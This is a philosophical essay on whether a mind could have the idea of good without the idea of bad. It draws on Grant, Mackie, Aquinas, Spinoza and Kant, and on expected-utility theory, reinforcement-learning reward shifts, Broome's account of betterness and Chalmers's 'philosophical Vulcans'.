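One might object that their word for concave surfaces would not mean what ours does. Grant replies that if this means only that their word is paired with a different word, it is true but trivial. If it means that they would follow a different rule in applying the word, it is false, since they would apply it to exactly the surfaces we call concave.

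Another objection is that concave and convex are two sides of the same thing, so a world with one must have the other. This is true of thin curved objects, such as a watch glass that is hollow from below and bulges from above, but not of every object with a concave surface. The far side of a hollowed block may be flat, and a cliff face can be concave without having a far side.

Suppose one of the inhabitants comes across a convex surface for the first time. She will call it flat if she has always used "flat" to mean "not concave", but if she has learned to recognize flatness as a feature of its own, she will know that she has no word for what she sees. Grant compares her with a child raised in a room where everything is red or blue, who is then shown something yellow. The child may call it "blue" if he took that word to mean "not red", or he may have no word for it. Nobody can tell while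 he stays in the room whether he has learned "blue" as a color of its own or only as "not red".

The same example can be built with values instead of surfaces. A mind finds some things good, such as meals, friendships and elegant proofs, and everything else neutral. Its idea of good contrasts with its idea of neutral, and it sorts meals and proofs as we do. When it has its first toothache, it may call the experience "neutral", because it uses that word for whatever isn't good, or it may realize that it has no idea that fits the experience. Neither response gives us a reason to say that it never understood what was good about the proofs.

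The comparison is imperfect because someone can sort surfaces without favoring any of them, but finding a meal good involves at least favoring having it. A mind that favors having the meal presumably ranks going without it lower. So the example allows for a mind without the idea of bad, but not obviously for one without the idea of worse. Grant also says that words like "real" and "genuine" differ from "concave" because what they require changes with the thing they describe. For example, a real friend can't be a sycophant, and a real oasis can't be a mirage. What "good" requires also changes between knives and people, so it isn't a simple descriptive word like "concave", and an argument about surfaces can't settle the question alone.

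His answer to Ryle helps with words of that kind. Suppose art historians discover that Vermeer painted none of the pictures attributed to him. "All Vermeers are false" would then be true and intelligible, even though there was no genuine Vermeer to compare them with. "Genuine Vermeer" would keep its meaning because people distinguish the genuine from the false in many other things, such as banknotes and antiques. Likewise, Descartes could intelligibly wonder whether the senses always deceive us, because he believed that reason was another source of knowledge that could expose the deception. Grant thinks Descartes was wrong to believe in such a source, but this mistake about knowledge doesn't make his doubt nonsense.

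Grant concedes several points. He agrees with Ryle that a mistake nobody could discover, even in principle, would not be a mistake. He also accepts that "universal counterfeiting" is meaningless, because counterfeiting is copying coins, and that "everything is material", in the ordinary sense of "material", is empty, because the word then contrasts with nothing. He adds that very little follows from this last point. Finally, he admits that if the people of his imaginary world could work out the idea of convexity themselves, their case would fit the polar principle, which is why he stipulates that they haven't.

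These concessions rule out a being that finds everything equally good in every respect and cannot conceive of anything falling short. Such a being would have nothing to contrast with good, and it is hard to see what would make its idea one of goodness rather than mere existence. But this being is much stranger than a mind that lacks only the idea of "bad".

Grant's result also conflicts with Singer's view. Singer praises the example of concave and convex as showing that either can exist without the other, but still counts the two as inseparable in meaning. Grant's point was that "concave" keeps its familiar meaning when nobody has thought of "convex". Grant has the better case here, since he describes speakers who use the word correctly without its partner, and Singer gives no comparable reason to think they couldn't.

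### Mackie on good that nobody would notice

Some believers use the claim about existence to explain evil, saying that even God could not have made good without it. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, J. L. Mackie (1955) examines this reply as part of his argument that evil is incompatible with an all-powerful and wholly good God.

He asks what sort of pair good and evil would have to be, and considers whether they might be like great and small. If "great" means "greater than something else", then nothing can be great unless something is small. But it would then be absurd to promote greatness, since making some things relatively greater makes others relatively smaller. A God who promoted goodness of this kind would have the paradoxical aim "that all things should be better than other things". If "great" instead means "of at least a certain size", one can sensibly promote it, but the whole universe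 might then expand until everything was great and nothing small.

The believer needs a pair whose members can't exist apart and yet oppose each other, so that it is reasonable to support one against the other, and neither sense provides such a pair. Mackie's dilemma applies well beyond theology. Anyone who thinks that good and bad are two ends of a comparison can easily explain why each needs the other, but must give up the idea that a thing might be good in its own right.

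Mackie disputes the reply that any quality needs its logical opposite, so that nothing could be red unless something were not red. He answers that evil is not the logical opposite of good unless it is merely the lack of good. He also doubts the general principle, because everything might have been red. We would then not have noticed redness or had a word for it, but things would still have been red. Similarly, he says, God might have made everything good, though we would not have noticed. Even if the principle were true, a single speck of another color would satisfy it, so it could justify no more than a "minute dose" of evil.

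Mackie thus rejects the claim about existence and accepts a version of the claim about noticing. The version he accepts does not require anything to be bad. We notice red because some things are not red, and those things can be any other color. By the same reasoning, we would notice good things as long as others were neutral. Justin McBrayer makes the same point about knowledge in *Counterpart and Appreciation Theodicies*: knowing that something is good may require knowing what it is for a thing not to be good, but the things that aren't good include neutral ones.

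McBrayer also considers whether people need to encounter actual evils to appreciate what is good. Knowing that something has a feature can't always require knowing something with the opposite feature. I can know that you are not a unicorn, for example, even though there are no unicorns. Full appreciation may require more. Peter van Inwagen suggested that God could have taught us to value good things by sending us vivid nightmares. Michael Martin suggested that God could have made us so responsive to stories and pictures that we learned about evil from art. McBrayer replies to van Inwagen that a convincing nightmare is itself bad, which is why parents comfort a child who has one. He also doubts that people who knew illness only from dreams and books would fully appreciate their health.

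That may well be true of humans, though some people have almost no negative feelings, which is a reason for caution. McBrayer notes that if the limitation comes from how humans are built, creatures without it could exist. It seems coherent to suppose that a mind could appreciate music by attending closely to it, without needing any memory of noise.

A narrower form of the existence claim survives these objections. McBrayer points out that some goods require something bad. Forgiveness requires that someone has done wrong, sympathy requires someone in trouble, and courage requires danger or hardship. Replacing the real evil with a false belief in one would not remove everything bad. If a man bravely rescued a child who was never in danger, the deception would be bad in itself. McBrayer adds that people deceived in this way would not have succeeded in forgiving or helping anyone. A mind in a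 world with nothing bad would therefore have to do without forgiveness, though it could still enjoy goods that don't require anything bad, such as sunshine.

### Aquinas: a God who loves and hates nothing

Several older accounts of God and of perfect human beings describe a mind that seems to value things on one side only. Thomas Aquinas gives an unusually precise account in the *Summa contra Gentiles* (c. 1260).

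He starts by denying that God has passions. A passion, as he uses the word, involves a change in the body, and God has no body. Some would be impossible for God even if they involved no bodily change. Sorrow concerns an evil that has befallen the one who feels it, and no evil can befall God. Hope concerns a good that one does not yet have, and God lacks nothing.

Joy and love, by contrast, don't imply a defect. In the chapter *That in God are delight and joy*, Aquinas defines joy as concerned with a good that is present. It requires only that the will rest in what it wills, so God can have it without any bodily thrill. To love someone is to will their good for their own sake. A man who stores wine to drink it doesn't love the wine in this sense, because he stores it for his own sake.

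Aquinas says that we wish good to those we love and evil to those we hate. But God cannot wish evil to anyone, he argues in *Of God and His Creatures* (Joseph Rickaby's English version), because a will always aims at something that appears good to it. It can aim at an evil only by mistaking it for a good, and God makes no mistakes. In the chapter on hatred, Aquinas adds that God wills some likeness of his own goodness in everything, and therefore wills the good of everything that exists.

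Aquinas has to explain why God says "Esau I have hated" in the Bible. He answers that in loving things, God wills that the contrary evils not exist, and we loosely call this hating those evils. God also wills some larger goods, such as justice, that involve the punishment or loss of particular creatures, and we loosely say that he hates those creatures. Rickaby, not fully satisfied, admits in a note to *That God hates nothing* that even orthodox theologians are far from agreed on the matter. In the later *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas wrote less cautiously that God loves sinners as beings that exist and hates them as sinners.

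The two works are easier to reconcile than they look. Aquinas's God hates nobody in the sense of wishing them ill, but he does hate sin in the sense of rejecting it. He also lacks every feeling that depends on a body or on a loss. He still has the idea of evil, because Aquinas held that God knows evil through knowing good, much as we know darkness through light. And he still rejects an alternative, since willing that a creature flourish includes willing that it not be ruined.

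Aquinas thought that hate depends on love, but not the reverse. He argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that we hate a thing only as contrary to something we love. If he is right, love without hate is coherent.

One can object that willing someone's good is too little to count as love. A mother who willed her son's good but felt no distress when he broke his leg would strike most of us as cold. Aquinas could reply that a mother's distress shows how much she has to lose, and that God has nothing to lose. But then his God is evidence for a mind that loves without hatred or grief only if love is an act of will, so someone who thinks that loving a person includes being open to grief will not accept the case.

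### Spinoza's free person

The philosopher Baruch Spinoza went further in at least one proposition. In Part IV of his *Ethics* (1677), he claims that if people were born free, they would form no concept of good and evil for as long as they remained free. By a free person, he means someone who is guided by reason alone and never controlled by outside causes.

Spinoza's proof starts from his earlier result that knowledge of evil is nothing but sadness that we are aware of. Sadness is a passage to lesser perfection, which for Spinoza means a loss of power. Each thing strives to keep itself in being, so nothing loses power through its own nature. Sadness must therefore come from outside and depend on confused or incomplete ideas. A person born free would have only adequate ideas, meaning complete and clear ones, and so would never be sad and would have no concept of evil. Spinoza adds that good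 and evil are correlates, so the person would have no concept of good either.

The last step is the polar principle again, which Spinoza states in half a sentence, almost three centuries before Malcolm. Without it, his own system suggests that a person born free would know good while knowing nothing of evil. He held that knowledge of good is joy that we are aware of, and that reason brings a joy and a desire of its own. A person born free would have that joy and be aware of it.

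Spinoza had a reason for treating good and evil as correlates. In the preface to Part IV he says that good and bad are nothing positive in things themselves, and that we form these notions by comparing things with one another. Music is good for someone who is melancholy, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for someone who is deaf. He later adds that a lesser good counts as an evil when it keeps us from a greater one. In this sense, good and evil are two ends of a comparison, like Mackie's relative "great" and "small". But then a free person who chose the better of two books to read would be treating the other as an evil without feeling any sadness. The proof seems to need "evil" to mean a felt loss at one step and the worse of two things compared at the next.

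In his scholium, or note, to the proposition, Spinoza first says that the hypothesis is false. He had argued that every human being is part of nature and is changed by other things, so no one is born free. We can conceive of someone born free only if we consider human nature apart from everything around it. He then reads the story of Adam in this light. On his reading, God forbade Adam to eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil because, once he had eaten, he would fear death more than he wanted to live.

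This admission is damaging by the standards set out earlier for conceiving a mind. The description of a person born free seems coherent as long as it leaves out the person's surroundings. Once it includes weather, hunger and other people, it is no longer coherent, at least by Spinoza's own principles.

Commentators disagree about how much of Spinoza's ethics the admission affects, since later propositions in Part IV still describe what a free person does. Jonathan Bennett, in *A Study of Spinoza's Ethics* (1984), treats the free person as a convenient limiting case, like an ideal gas in physics, which no real gas matches but which helps explain how real gases behave. Steven Nadler holds that the free person is a human being who could exist, with passions that reason keeps in check, and that only the person *born* free is impossible. Nadler's reading has the advantage of explaining why Spinoza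 says that a free person avoids dangers as well as overcoming them, since setting out to avoid a danger seems to require some notion that things can be bad for oneself.

Spinoza also describes an attainable state that comes close to valuing one side only. A sick man, he says, eats food he dislikes because he is afraid of dying. A healthy man enjoys his meal, and so gets more out of life than if he feared death and directly tried to avoid it. Both men avoid starving, the healthy one without thinking about it. He could form the idea of starving, but it plays no part in why he eats.

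No one can be born free, but a person who was would feel no sadness and have no concept of evil. If good and evil are correlates, this person would have no concept of good either. Joy and desire would remain, so the person would still pursue some things and pass over others. An onlooker could sort those things into accepted and rejected, but the person would not think of the rejected ones as bad.

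### Spinoza's God

Spinoza's God feels neither joy nor sadness. This God, which Spinoza also calls Nature, is the single infinite being of which everything is a part or an aspect, rather than a person who made the world. In Part V of the *Ethics* he argues that God has no passions, because all ideas are adequate as they are in God. He defines joy as a passage to greater perfection and sadness as a passage to less, and God, being already completely perfect, can undergo neither change. He defines love as joy together with the idea of its cause, and hate as sadness together with the idea of its cause. It follows that, strictly speaking, God doesn't love or hate anyone.

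Spinoza's exclusion is more even-handed than Aquinas's, and he also denies that God acts for the sake of anything good. These claims alone would make his God an example of something that thinks but does not value. But later in Part V he says that God loves himself with an infinite intellectual love, and in doing so loves human beings. Spinoza's definitions rule out such love if it includes ordinary joy, and he seems to mean a different state, an enjoyment of perfection that God has always had.

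That is nearly what Aquinas meant by joy, a will at rest in a good it possesses. Part of his disagreement with Spinoza over whether God feels joy comes from how each defines the word. Spinoza's God feels neither ordinary joy nor ordinary sadness, and what remains is either an enjoyment with no opposite or no valuing at all, depending on how seriously one takes the later passages. A rejected alternative is harder to find in Spinoza than in Aquinas, because Spinoza held that everything follows from God's nature and could not have turned out differently.

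### Kant's holy will

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant explains that human beings experience the moral law as a command, an "ought", because we can see that an action would be good and still not want to do it. A perfectly good will, which he calls holy, would follow the same law. But Kant says "ought" would not apply to it, because by its own nature it would necessarily want what the law requires.

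Kant remarks elsewhere that it would be foolish to command people to seek their own happiness, because they unavoidably do so. A holy will would be honest in roughly the same way, without needing a command.

A holy will would feel no temptation or constraint. It would also lack what Kant calls respect for the law, a feeling he thinks is possible only for beings with inclinations that the law can humble. But it would still have the moral law, which distinguishes right actions from wrong ones. A will that necessarily tells the truth, and understands why, has to grasp what lying would be in order to grasp what its principle excludes. Similarly, someone who could never be tempted to steal a neighbor's bicycle still knows what theft is and thinks it wrong. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant treats both good and evil as objects of practical reason, which requires us to desire good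 and shun evil. So the holy will still has the full opposition between good and evil, even though it chooses good without effort.

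## Ranking things without calling any of them good or bad

A mind could think some outcomes better than others without having the ideas of good and bad. A traveller who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking has a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. He has no zero point, the level that would divide good outcomes from bad ones. He can still decide whether to give up a seat on the bus for a chance of the train, at the risk of having to walk, without knowing how good the train is or how bad the walk is.

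### Choosing between gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent's choices between gambles follow a simple pattern if its preferences meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, there is some gamble on A and C that it finds neither better nor worse than B.
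4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers any gamble that includes A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Such an agent chooses as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and took the gamble with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The conditions refer only to preference and indifference, not to good or bad.

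We can work out the traveller's utilities from his choices. We assign 10 to the train and -10 to walking, then offer him either the bus for certain or a gamble that gives him the train or walking. If he is indifferent when the gamble is a fair coin toss, the bus is halfway between the other two and gets 0. But 10 and -10 were arbitrary. If we had started with 1010 and 990, the bus would have got 1000.

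| Option | Expected utility with 10, 0, -10 | Expected utility with 1010, 1000, 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of the train, otherwise walking | 2 | 1002 |
| The bus for certain | 0 | 1000 |
| 40% chance of the train, otherwise walking | -2 | 998 |

Both scales put the options, and every other gamble, in the same order. The probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, so adding 1000 to each outcome raises each gamble's expected utility by exactly 1000. In general, we can replace any utility scale u with u' = au + b, where a is greater than 0, without changing any choice. The theorem doesn't determine the scale any more precisely than that. The choices therefore don't depend on the minus sign in front of the 10 for walking.

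Temperature in Celsius works the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out, we can meaningfully compare differences in temperature: going from 27°C to 29°C is the same increase as going from 41°C to 43°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is only the temperature at which water freezes. Likewise, we can infer from the traveller's utilities that the step from walking to the bus is as large as the step from the bus to the train, but not that the train is good.

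The theorem is only about the traveller's choices, which would be the same whether he loved all three ways of travelling or loathed all three. So it shows that an agent can choose consistently without a zero point, but not that anyone actually lacks one.

### People choose from a reference point

Human choices do depend on where the zero between gains and losses is. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked one group to imagine that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds. They then had to choose between another 500 for certain and a coin toss for another 1,000 or nothing. Eighty-four percent took the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and a coin toss to lose either 1,000 or nothing. Sixty-nine percent chose the coin toss.

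The two groups faced the same choice between ending up 1,500 richer for certain and having an equal chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer. An agent that cared only about its final wealth would choose the same way in both cases. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people evaluate changes from a reference point, here the money they had just imagined receiving. People count outcomes above it as gains and outcomes below it as losses, and losses weigh more heavily. Kahneman and Tversky's theory therefore needs a natural zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whereas most other attempts to measure preferences do not.

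This zero doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones, since the same 1,500 was a gain of 500 for one group and a loss of 500 for the other. People reset their reference point when their circumstances change. Having a reference point seems to be a fact about human psychology, and the theorem gives no reason to think a mind needs one to choose.

### Adding a constant to every reward

The traveller's choices are one-off, but a zero might become necessary for an agent that has to learn from experience. Reinforcement learning is the standard mathematical model of such agents. At each step the agent takes an action, observes the result, and receives a number called a reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but counts later rewards for less. It multiplies a reward one step later by a discount factor g between 0 and 1, a reward two steps later by g², and so on. The value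 of a situation is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from it.

Suppose someone adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends. The value of every situation then rises by

c + gc + g²c + ... = c/(1-g).

For example, let g be 0.9, and suppose a robot must choose between a route that gives it -1 at every step forever and another that gives it -3. The routes are worth -10 and -30. If we add 5 to every reward, the robot gets 4 or 2 at every step, and the routes are worth 40 and 20. Both values rise by 50, so the first route is still better by 20. The robot therefore behaves the same whether its designer wrote the rewards as "punishments" or as "treats".

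Daswani and Leike (2015) make the same point in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The best actions stay best after such a shift, and an action slightly worse than the best stays worse by the same amount.

### An agent that can stop

The sign of the reward does matter if the agent can end the task, for example by leaving a maze. Leaving is worth 0, because no rewards follow it. With g at 0.9, an agent that gets -1 at every step can expect -10 if it carries on forever, so it does better to leave as soon as it can. If we add 2 to every reward, it gets +1 at every step and can expect +10 by carrying on forever, so it does better to stay.

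The shift changes the choice here because the agent gets the extra 2 only while the task continues. If we also give it 2 at every step after it has left, leaving is worth 20 and staying is worth 10, so the agent leaves, as it did before the shift. The zero that mattered was the reward for being out of the maze, which we had set by giving nothing there. A negative reward in such a task therefore means that continuing is worse than stopping, which is still a comparison between two alternatives.

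We could say that an agent that can stop finds its existence good or bad, as long as we mean only that it ranks continuing above or below stopping. That ranking would not imply that anything in the maze causes the agent pain.

### Better or worse than expected

Many learning agents use another quantity that has a sign. When an agent moves from situation s to situation s' and receives reward r, its prediction error is

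r + gV(s') - V(s),

where V is its current estimate of a situation's value. The error is positive if things have turned out better than the agent expected and negative if they have turned out worse. The agent uses it to correct its estimates.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves this error unchanged, at least in an endless task once the agent has adjusted its estimates. Each reward goes up by c and each estimate by c/(1-g), so the new error is

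(r + c) + g[V(s') + c/(1-g)] - [V(s) + c/(1-g)].

The constants add up to c - (1-g) × c/(1-g), which is 0. Suppose the agent expected 20, received 3, and is now in a situation it values at 21. With g at 0.9, the error is 3 + 18.9 - 20 = 1.9. If we add 5 to every reward, the error is 8 + 63.9 - 70, which is also 1.9. Multiplying every reward by a positive number would change the size of the error but not its sign.

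Daswani and Leike propose defining an agent's happiness as this prediction error, so that the agent is happy when the error is positive and unhappy when it is negative. They set aside whether the agent is conscious. They distinguish happiness from reward, which they identify with pleasure. Their main argument against equating the two is that adding a large constant to the rewards would then make the agent much happier, although its problem had not changed in any way it could detect.

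In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just before she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small pleasant surprise, but her prospects are now much worse, so on balance she is unhappy. If she had been certain all along that the plane would crash, the announcement would hardly change her expectations, and she would be happy about the drink.

Daswani and Leike tested the idea on data from a smartphone game that 18,420 people had played. Players chose between certain rewards and gambles, and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. The average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56. A model that equated happiness with accumulated reward did about as well, at 0.59. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive, because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which made surprise and reward hard to tell apart.

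Under this definition, an agent that understands its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel out. Daswani and Leike connect this with studies in which people mostly returned to their usual level of happiness after a major event. But the definition also implies, oddly, that somebody in constant pain who has learned exactly what to expect is not unhappy. Calling the pain a negative reward doesn't help, since in an endless task we could make every reward positive by adding a constant. Reward, as this theory defines it, seems to leave out whatever makes pain bad.

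The prediction error is still useful as a description of surprise, because it can be positive or negative even when an agent's rewards have no meaningful zero. Its sign shows whether the reward was higher or lower than the agent expected, so it is another comparison. If nothing in the agent's world happens by chance and the agent has learned that world completely, every error is zero, but the agent still ranks its options and picks the best.

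An agent could even have only positive errors. Daswani and Leike describe one whose estimates are permanently stuck below the lowest value possible in its world, so everything is a pleasant surprise. But such an agent wouldn't act sensibly, because it can't learn which actions are worth taking. An agent that learns from its errors finds out what to do partly through disappointment.

### From "better" to "good"

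A mind that has only the idea of "better" may be able to work out an idea of "good" from it. The simplest method, which Albert Brogan proposed in 1919, is to call something good if it is better than its negation and bad if it is worse. Like Scheler's second law, this implausibly implies that the silence in the Sahara is bad, since a string quartet there would presumably be better.

Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa avoided it in *On the Logic of "Intrinsically Better"* (1966). They define a state of affairs as indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. An example might be that the number of sand grains in the Sahara is odd. Something is good if it is better than some indifferent state, and bad if some indifferent state is better than it. The silence in the desert can now be neutral, if it is neither better nor worse than the odd number of grains. The mind finds its zero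 point by looking through its ranking for indifferent states.

Chisholm and Sosa's definitions of good and bad assume that at least one state is indifferent, as Zimmerman (1983) points out in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*. He sees no problem with this assumption, and for humans it does seem safe. But a mind might have a preference about everything, down to the number of sand grains. Its ranking would be very detailed, yet by these definitions nothing in it would be good or bad. That seems wrong if the ranking includes friendship and torture. Gustafsson (2016), in *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, complains more generally that earlier definitions of this kind rule out some reasonable theories of value by fiat.

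The philosopher John Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that anyone who knew, for every pair of things, which was better would know all there is to know about goodness. He argues that goodness, unlike width and attractiveness, has no true zero. "The Mississippi is wide" means only that it is wider than a typical river, but "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower, so width has a true zero. The zero for attractiveness is somewhere in the middle of its scale, between the attractive and the repellent.

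When we call something good, he says, we usually have a standard of comparison in mind, and the zero depends on which comparison we intend. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. To say that somebody's life is good may mean that it is better for her to go on living than to die now, the kind of comparison the agent in the maze makes between staying and leaving. Or it may mean that it is better that she lived than that she never existed.

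Broome also mentions a method from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which measures everything against a proposition that is bound to be true. Learning that such a proposition is true changes nothing, so its utility equals the agent's overall expected utility. Suppose the traveller thinks there is an 80 percent chance of having to walk, and a 10 percent chance each of the bus and the train. On the scale from 10 to -10, his expected utility is -7, so the bus, at 0, would be good news. If he thinks there is an 80 percent chance of the train and a 10 percent chance each of the others, his expected utility is 7, and the same bus would be bad news. Adding 1000 to all the utilities changes neither result. Like the prediction error, this method sorts outcomes by whether they are better or worse than expected.

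The most serious candidate Broome considers for a true zero is an empty life, with none of the things that make a life go well or badly. If pleasure and pain were the only such things, an empty life would have neither. He accepts that a person's wellbeing has a natural zero of this kind. But suppose somebody is unconscious from birth to death. We can still ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived, and the answer might be yes. If that question is open, the meaning of the words alone doesn't settle that an empty life is neither good nor bad.

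If Broome is right, a mind that ranks everything has the information it needs to use the word "good". It would lack only our habit of comparing things with a standard we leave unstated. That makes such a mind easier to conceive of, but also less different from ours. Since wellbeing has a natural zero, a mind with pleasures and pains would have positive and negative feelings even if its ranking had no such division.

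However, the ranking must be broad. Hansson and Liu (2014), in *From Good to Better*, work in the other direction, defining "better" from what counts as good in a given context. They find that one can't recover "good" and "bad" from the resulting ranking. Similarly, a list of children in order of height doesn't show which are tall. Broome can agree, since his claim is about a ranking of everything. A traveller who has ranked only the train, the bus and walking, for example, hasn't compared any of them with staying at home.

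### Whether "worse" is already a kind of "bad"

"Better" and "worse" are opposites, so one can object that this mind still has oppositions of value. But they are opposites only as the two ends of one relation, which Berker would class with lender and borrower. Logicians use a single symbol for both, since "A is better than B" and "B is worse than A" express the same fact. Calling the bus bad would put it on one side of a line between good and bad, but calling it worse than the train doesn't, because it is also better than walking.

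The objection still has some force when there are only two options. If the traveller must choose between the train and the bus, and ranks the bus lower, that counts against the bus and leads him to reject it, much as judging it bad would. But he has no reason to hold this against the bus in other comparisons. So his mind has an opposition of value in a thin sense. Without even that, it would have no preferences, and whether a mind could function without preferences is a separate and harder question.

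A stronger version of the objection is that "better" makes no sense unless something is good or bad, and that one thing can be better than another only if it contains more good or less bad. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023), in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, looks for counterexamples. Someone might think an empty canvas would be better with a yellow spot on it, without thinking that either the spot or the spotted canvas has value. Or your partner might move an armchair you had no opinion about, and you might say it is better there because you can now reach the lamp without getting up. It would be strange to insist that you must regard reaching the lamp as good for its own sake.

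A defender can reply that reaching the lamp is good as a means, perhaps to reading in comfort, or that the yellow spot is the start of a good painting. Rønnow-Rasmussen treats this as the more promising defence but doesn't claim to have settled the question. His examples may not be able to settle it, because people can always think of a purpose for a chair or a painting. Broome's account gives a more direct answer. If "good" means "better than some standard", then "better" is the more basic idea and can't depend on "good" for its meaning.

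### Wanting a saucer of mud

A different objection is that to want a thing is already to see it as good. Many philosophers have agreed with Aquinas on this claim, usually called the guise of the good. If it is true, the traveller can't want to take the train without thinking there is something good about it.

The best-known argument for it comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She imagines somebody who says "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we couldn't make sense of him unless he told us what was desirable about the mud. If he said he enjoyed its rich river smell, we would understand him, even if we didn't share his taste.

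David Velleman disagreed in *The Guise of the Good* (1992). He accepts that to want something is to treat it as something to be brought about, but denies that this amounts to judging it good. If I imagine that it is raining, I treat that as true, but I am not trying to get the truth right, as I would be if I believed it. In the same way, I can want something without trying to get right whether it deserves to be brought about. Velleman points out that a playful person wants to do things that he sees as having no particular value, and that a self-destructive person wants things because they are harmful. If these people were secretly aiming at the good, they would not be in these moods.

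Velleman's cases are convincing, and Rønnow-Rasmussen describes the guise of the good as controversial. Anscombe's example seems to be about when we can understand a person, not what a person can want. Suppose the man saves up for his mud, turns down clay, and walks across town in the rain to get the mud. We would be baffled, but we could hardly deny that he wanted it. His preferences could also meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which put no limit on what an agent may rank highest.

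Even if Anscombe is right, her demand is easier to meet for a ranking than for a bare want. If we ask the traveller what is desirable about the train, he can answer that it is faster than the bus. That explains his choice without calling the train fast or the bus slow.

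## Consciousness without pleasure or pain

The traveller could still rank the train, the bus and walking even if he felt no pleasure or pain on any of them. Chalmers imagines philosophical Vulcans, conscious beings who have preferences like these but never feel pleasure or pain.

### What Vulcans have and what they lack

A philosophical Vulcan is conscious but has no capacity for affect, and this would show in its behavior. Chalmers says that Vulcans wouldn't eat good food for enjoyment or display anger or joy. They could still pursue goals, including their own interests, because they judged these important.

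The name comes from the television series *Star Trek*, whose Vulcans are much less extreme. They presumably feel bodily pleasure and pain. They also have emotions, which they have learned to control, though they lose that control every few years. Spock, the most famous of them, is half human.

Philosophical Vulcans also differ from philosophical zombies, which are imaginary beings that function like humans but have no experiences. A Vulcan watching a sunset experiences the red but takes no pleasure in it, while a zombie can describe the sunset correctly without experiencing the red.

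Philosophers had imagined similar beings before. In 1994 Galen Strawson described the Aldebaranians, who have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no affect. Inner states very like desires combine with their beliefs to make them move as if they had goals. Strawson used the Aldebaranians to examine how desire is related to feeling. In 1999 Peter Carruthers described Phenumb, who can feel pain but has no feelings connected with his desires, so he feels nothing about succeeding or failing. Carruthers argued that Phenumb has moral status. Chalmers credits both philosophers and calls Phenumb a partial Vulcan.

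Someone imagining a Vulcan can easily leave in some feeling by accident. In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which a motorcyclist who has survived a crash is pleased to be alive, though a powerful anesthetic has removed all his bodily sensations. A Vulcan couldn't feel even this kind of pleasure. It also couldn't feel a craving, which Smithies counts as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. He adds that imagining somebody with severe depression isn't enough, because depression reduces the capacity for pleasure without removing it. A Vulcan would also lack the quiet satisfaction of finishing a proof, which is probably easy to overlook.

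### The argument from neutral experiences

Chalmers replies fairly briefly to people who think that Vulcans are inconceivable. We can set out his case as four claims:

1. Many perceptions and thoughts seem neither pleasant nor unpleasant.
2. Affect can be positive or negative, and between the two there is a neutral point.
3. If some experiences can be neutral, a mind could have only neutral experiences, all its life.
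4. Such a mind could still act, because judging a goal important can move it to pursue that goal.

Some ordinary experiences seem neutral, such as glancing at a corner of the ceiling or remembering that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. But Chalmers says only that the affect in such states seems insignificant or nonexistent. Some affect could still be present, since a trace of boredom too faint to notice would also seem like nothing.

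Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, thinks that valence runs all through human thought, in the feeling of effort, in curiosity, and in the ease with which some ideas come to mind. Someone who looks for these feelings may start to find even looking at a ceiling slightly dull, so introspection can't prove that any human experience is exactly neutral.

To show that Vulcans are inconceivable, however, an opponent would have to prove that thinking can't occur without some such feeling. Shepherd says this would require a link between thought and affect that we could discover by reasoning alone. He doubts there is one, since we can easily talk about desires and preferences that aren't conscious. Even if every human thought comes with a trace of feeling, that may be a fact about human brains rather than about thinking in general.

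The claim about a neutral point is also plausible. Chalmers notes that standard scientific models allow affective states to be positive, negative or neutral. A bath that starts pleasantly warm and ends unpleasantly cold presumably passes through a moment when it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Having two opposites doesn't guarantee a middle, since one could imagine a creature whose feelings jumped straight from pleasant to unpleasant, but human feelings don't seem to work like that.

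But being at the neutral point differs from having no affect. Somebody who feels neutral about the bath can feel pleasure and discomfort but at that moment feels neither, just as water at 0°C still has a temperature. A Vulcan lacks this capacity altogether, as the number 7 lacks a temperature. A life can also be neutral because large amounts of pleasure and pain offset each other. Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, describes a person called Peaks, whose wonderful and horrendous experiences exactly cancel out, so that Peaks has a neutral life on balance but more affect than most of us.

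Another of his examples suggests that having no capacity for affect might feel just like being at the neutral point. A patient called El has to stay awake during deep surgery. An ordinary painkiller would leave her anxious, so the doctors offer a drug that makes the whole experience neutral by acting on the parts of the brain responsible for positive and negative feelings. The drug sometimes causes lasting damage, so they could instead remove those parts during the operation and then put them back exactly as they were. Van der Deijl says El would have the same experience either way, although she loses the capacity for affect only if the doctors remove the parts.

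That seems right, and it helps us imagine a Vulcan's experience, which would be like a neutral hour in an ordinary life. The example can't show that such an hour is possible, since van der Deijl stipulates that El stays conscious without those parts of her brain. But nothing in the description looks contradictory.

### From a neutral hour to a neutral life

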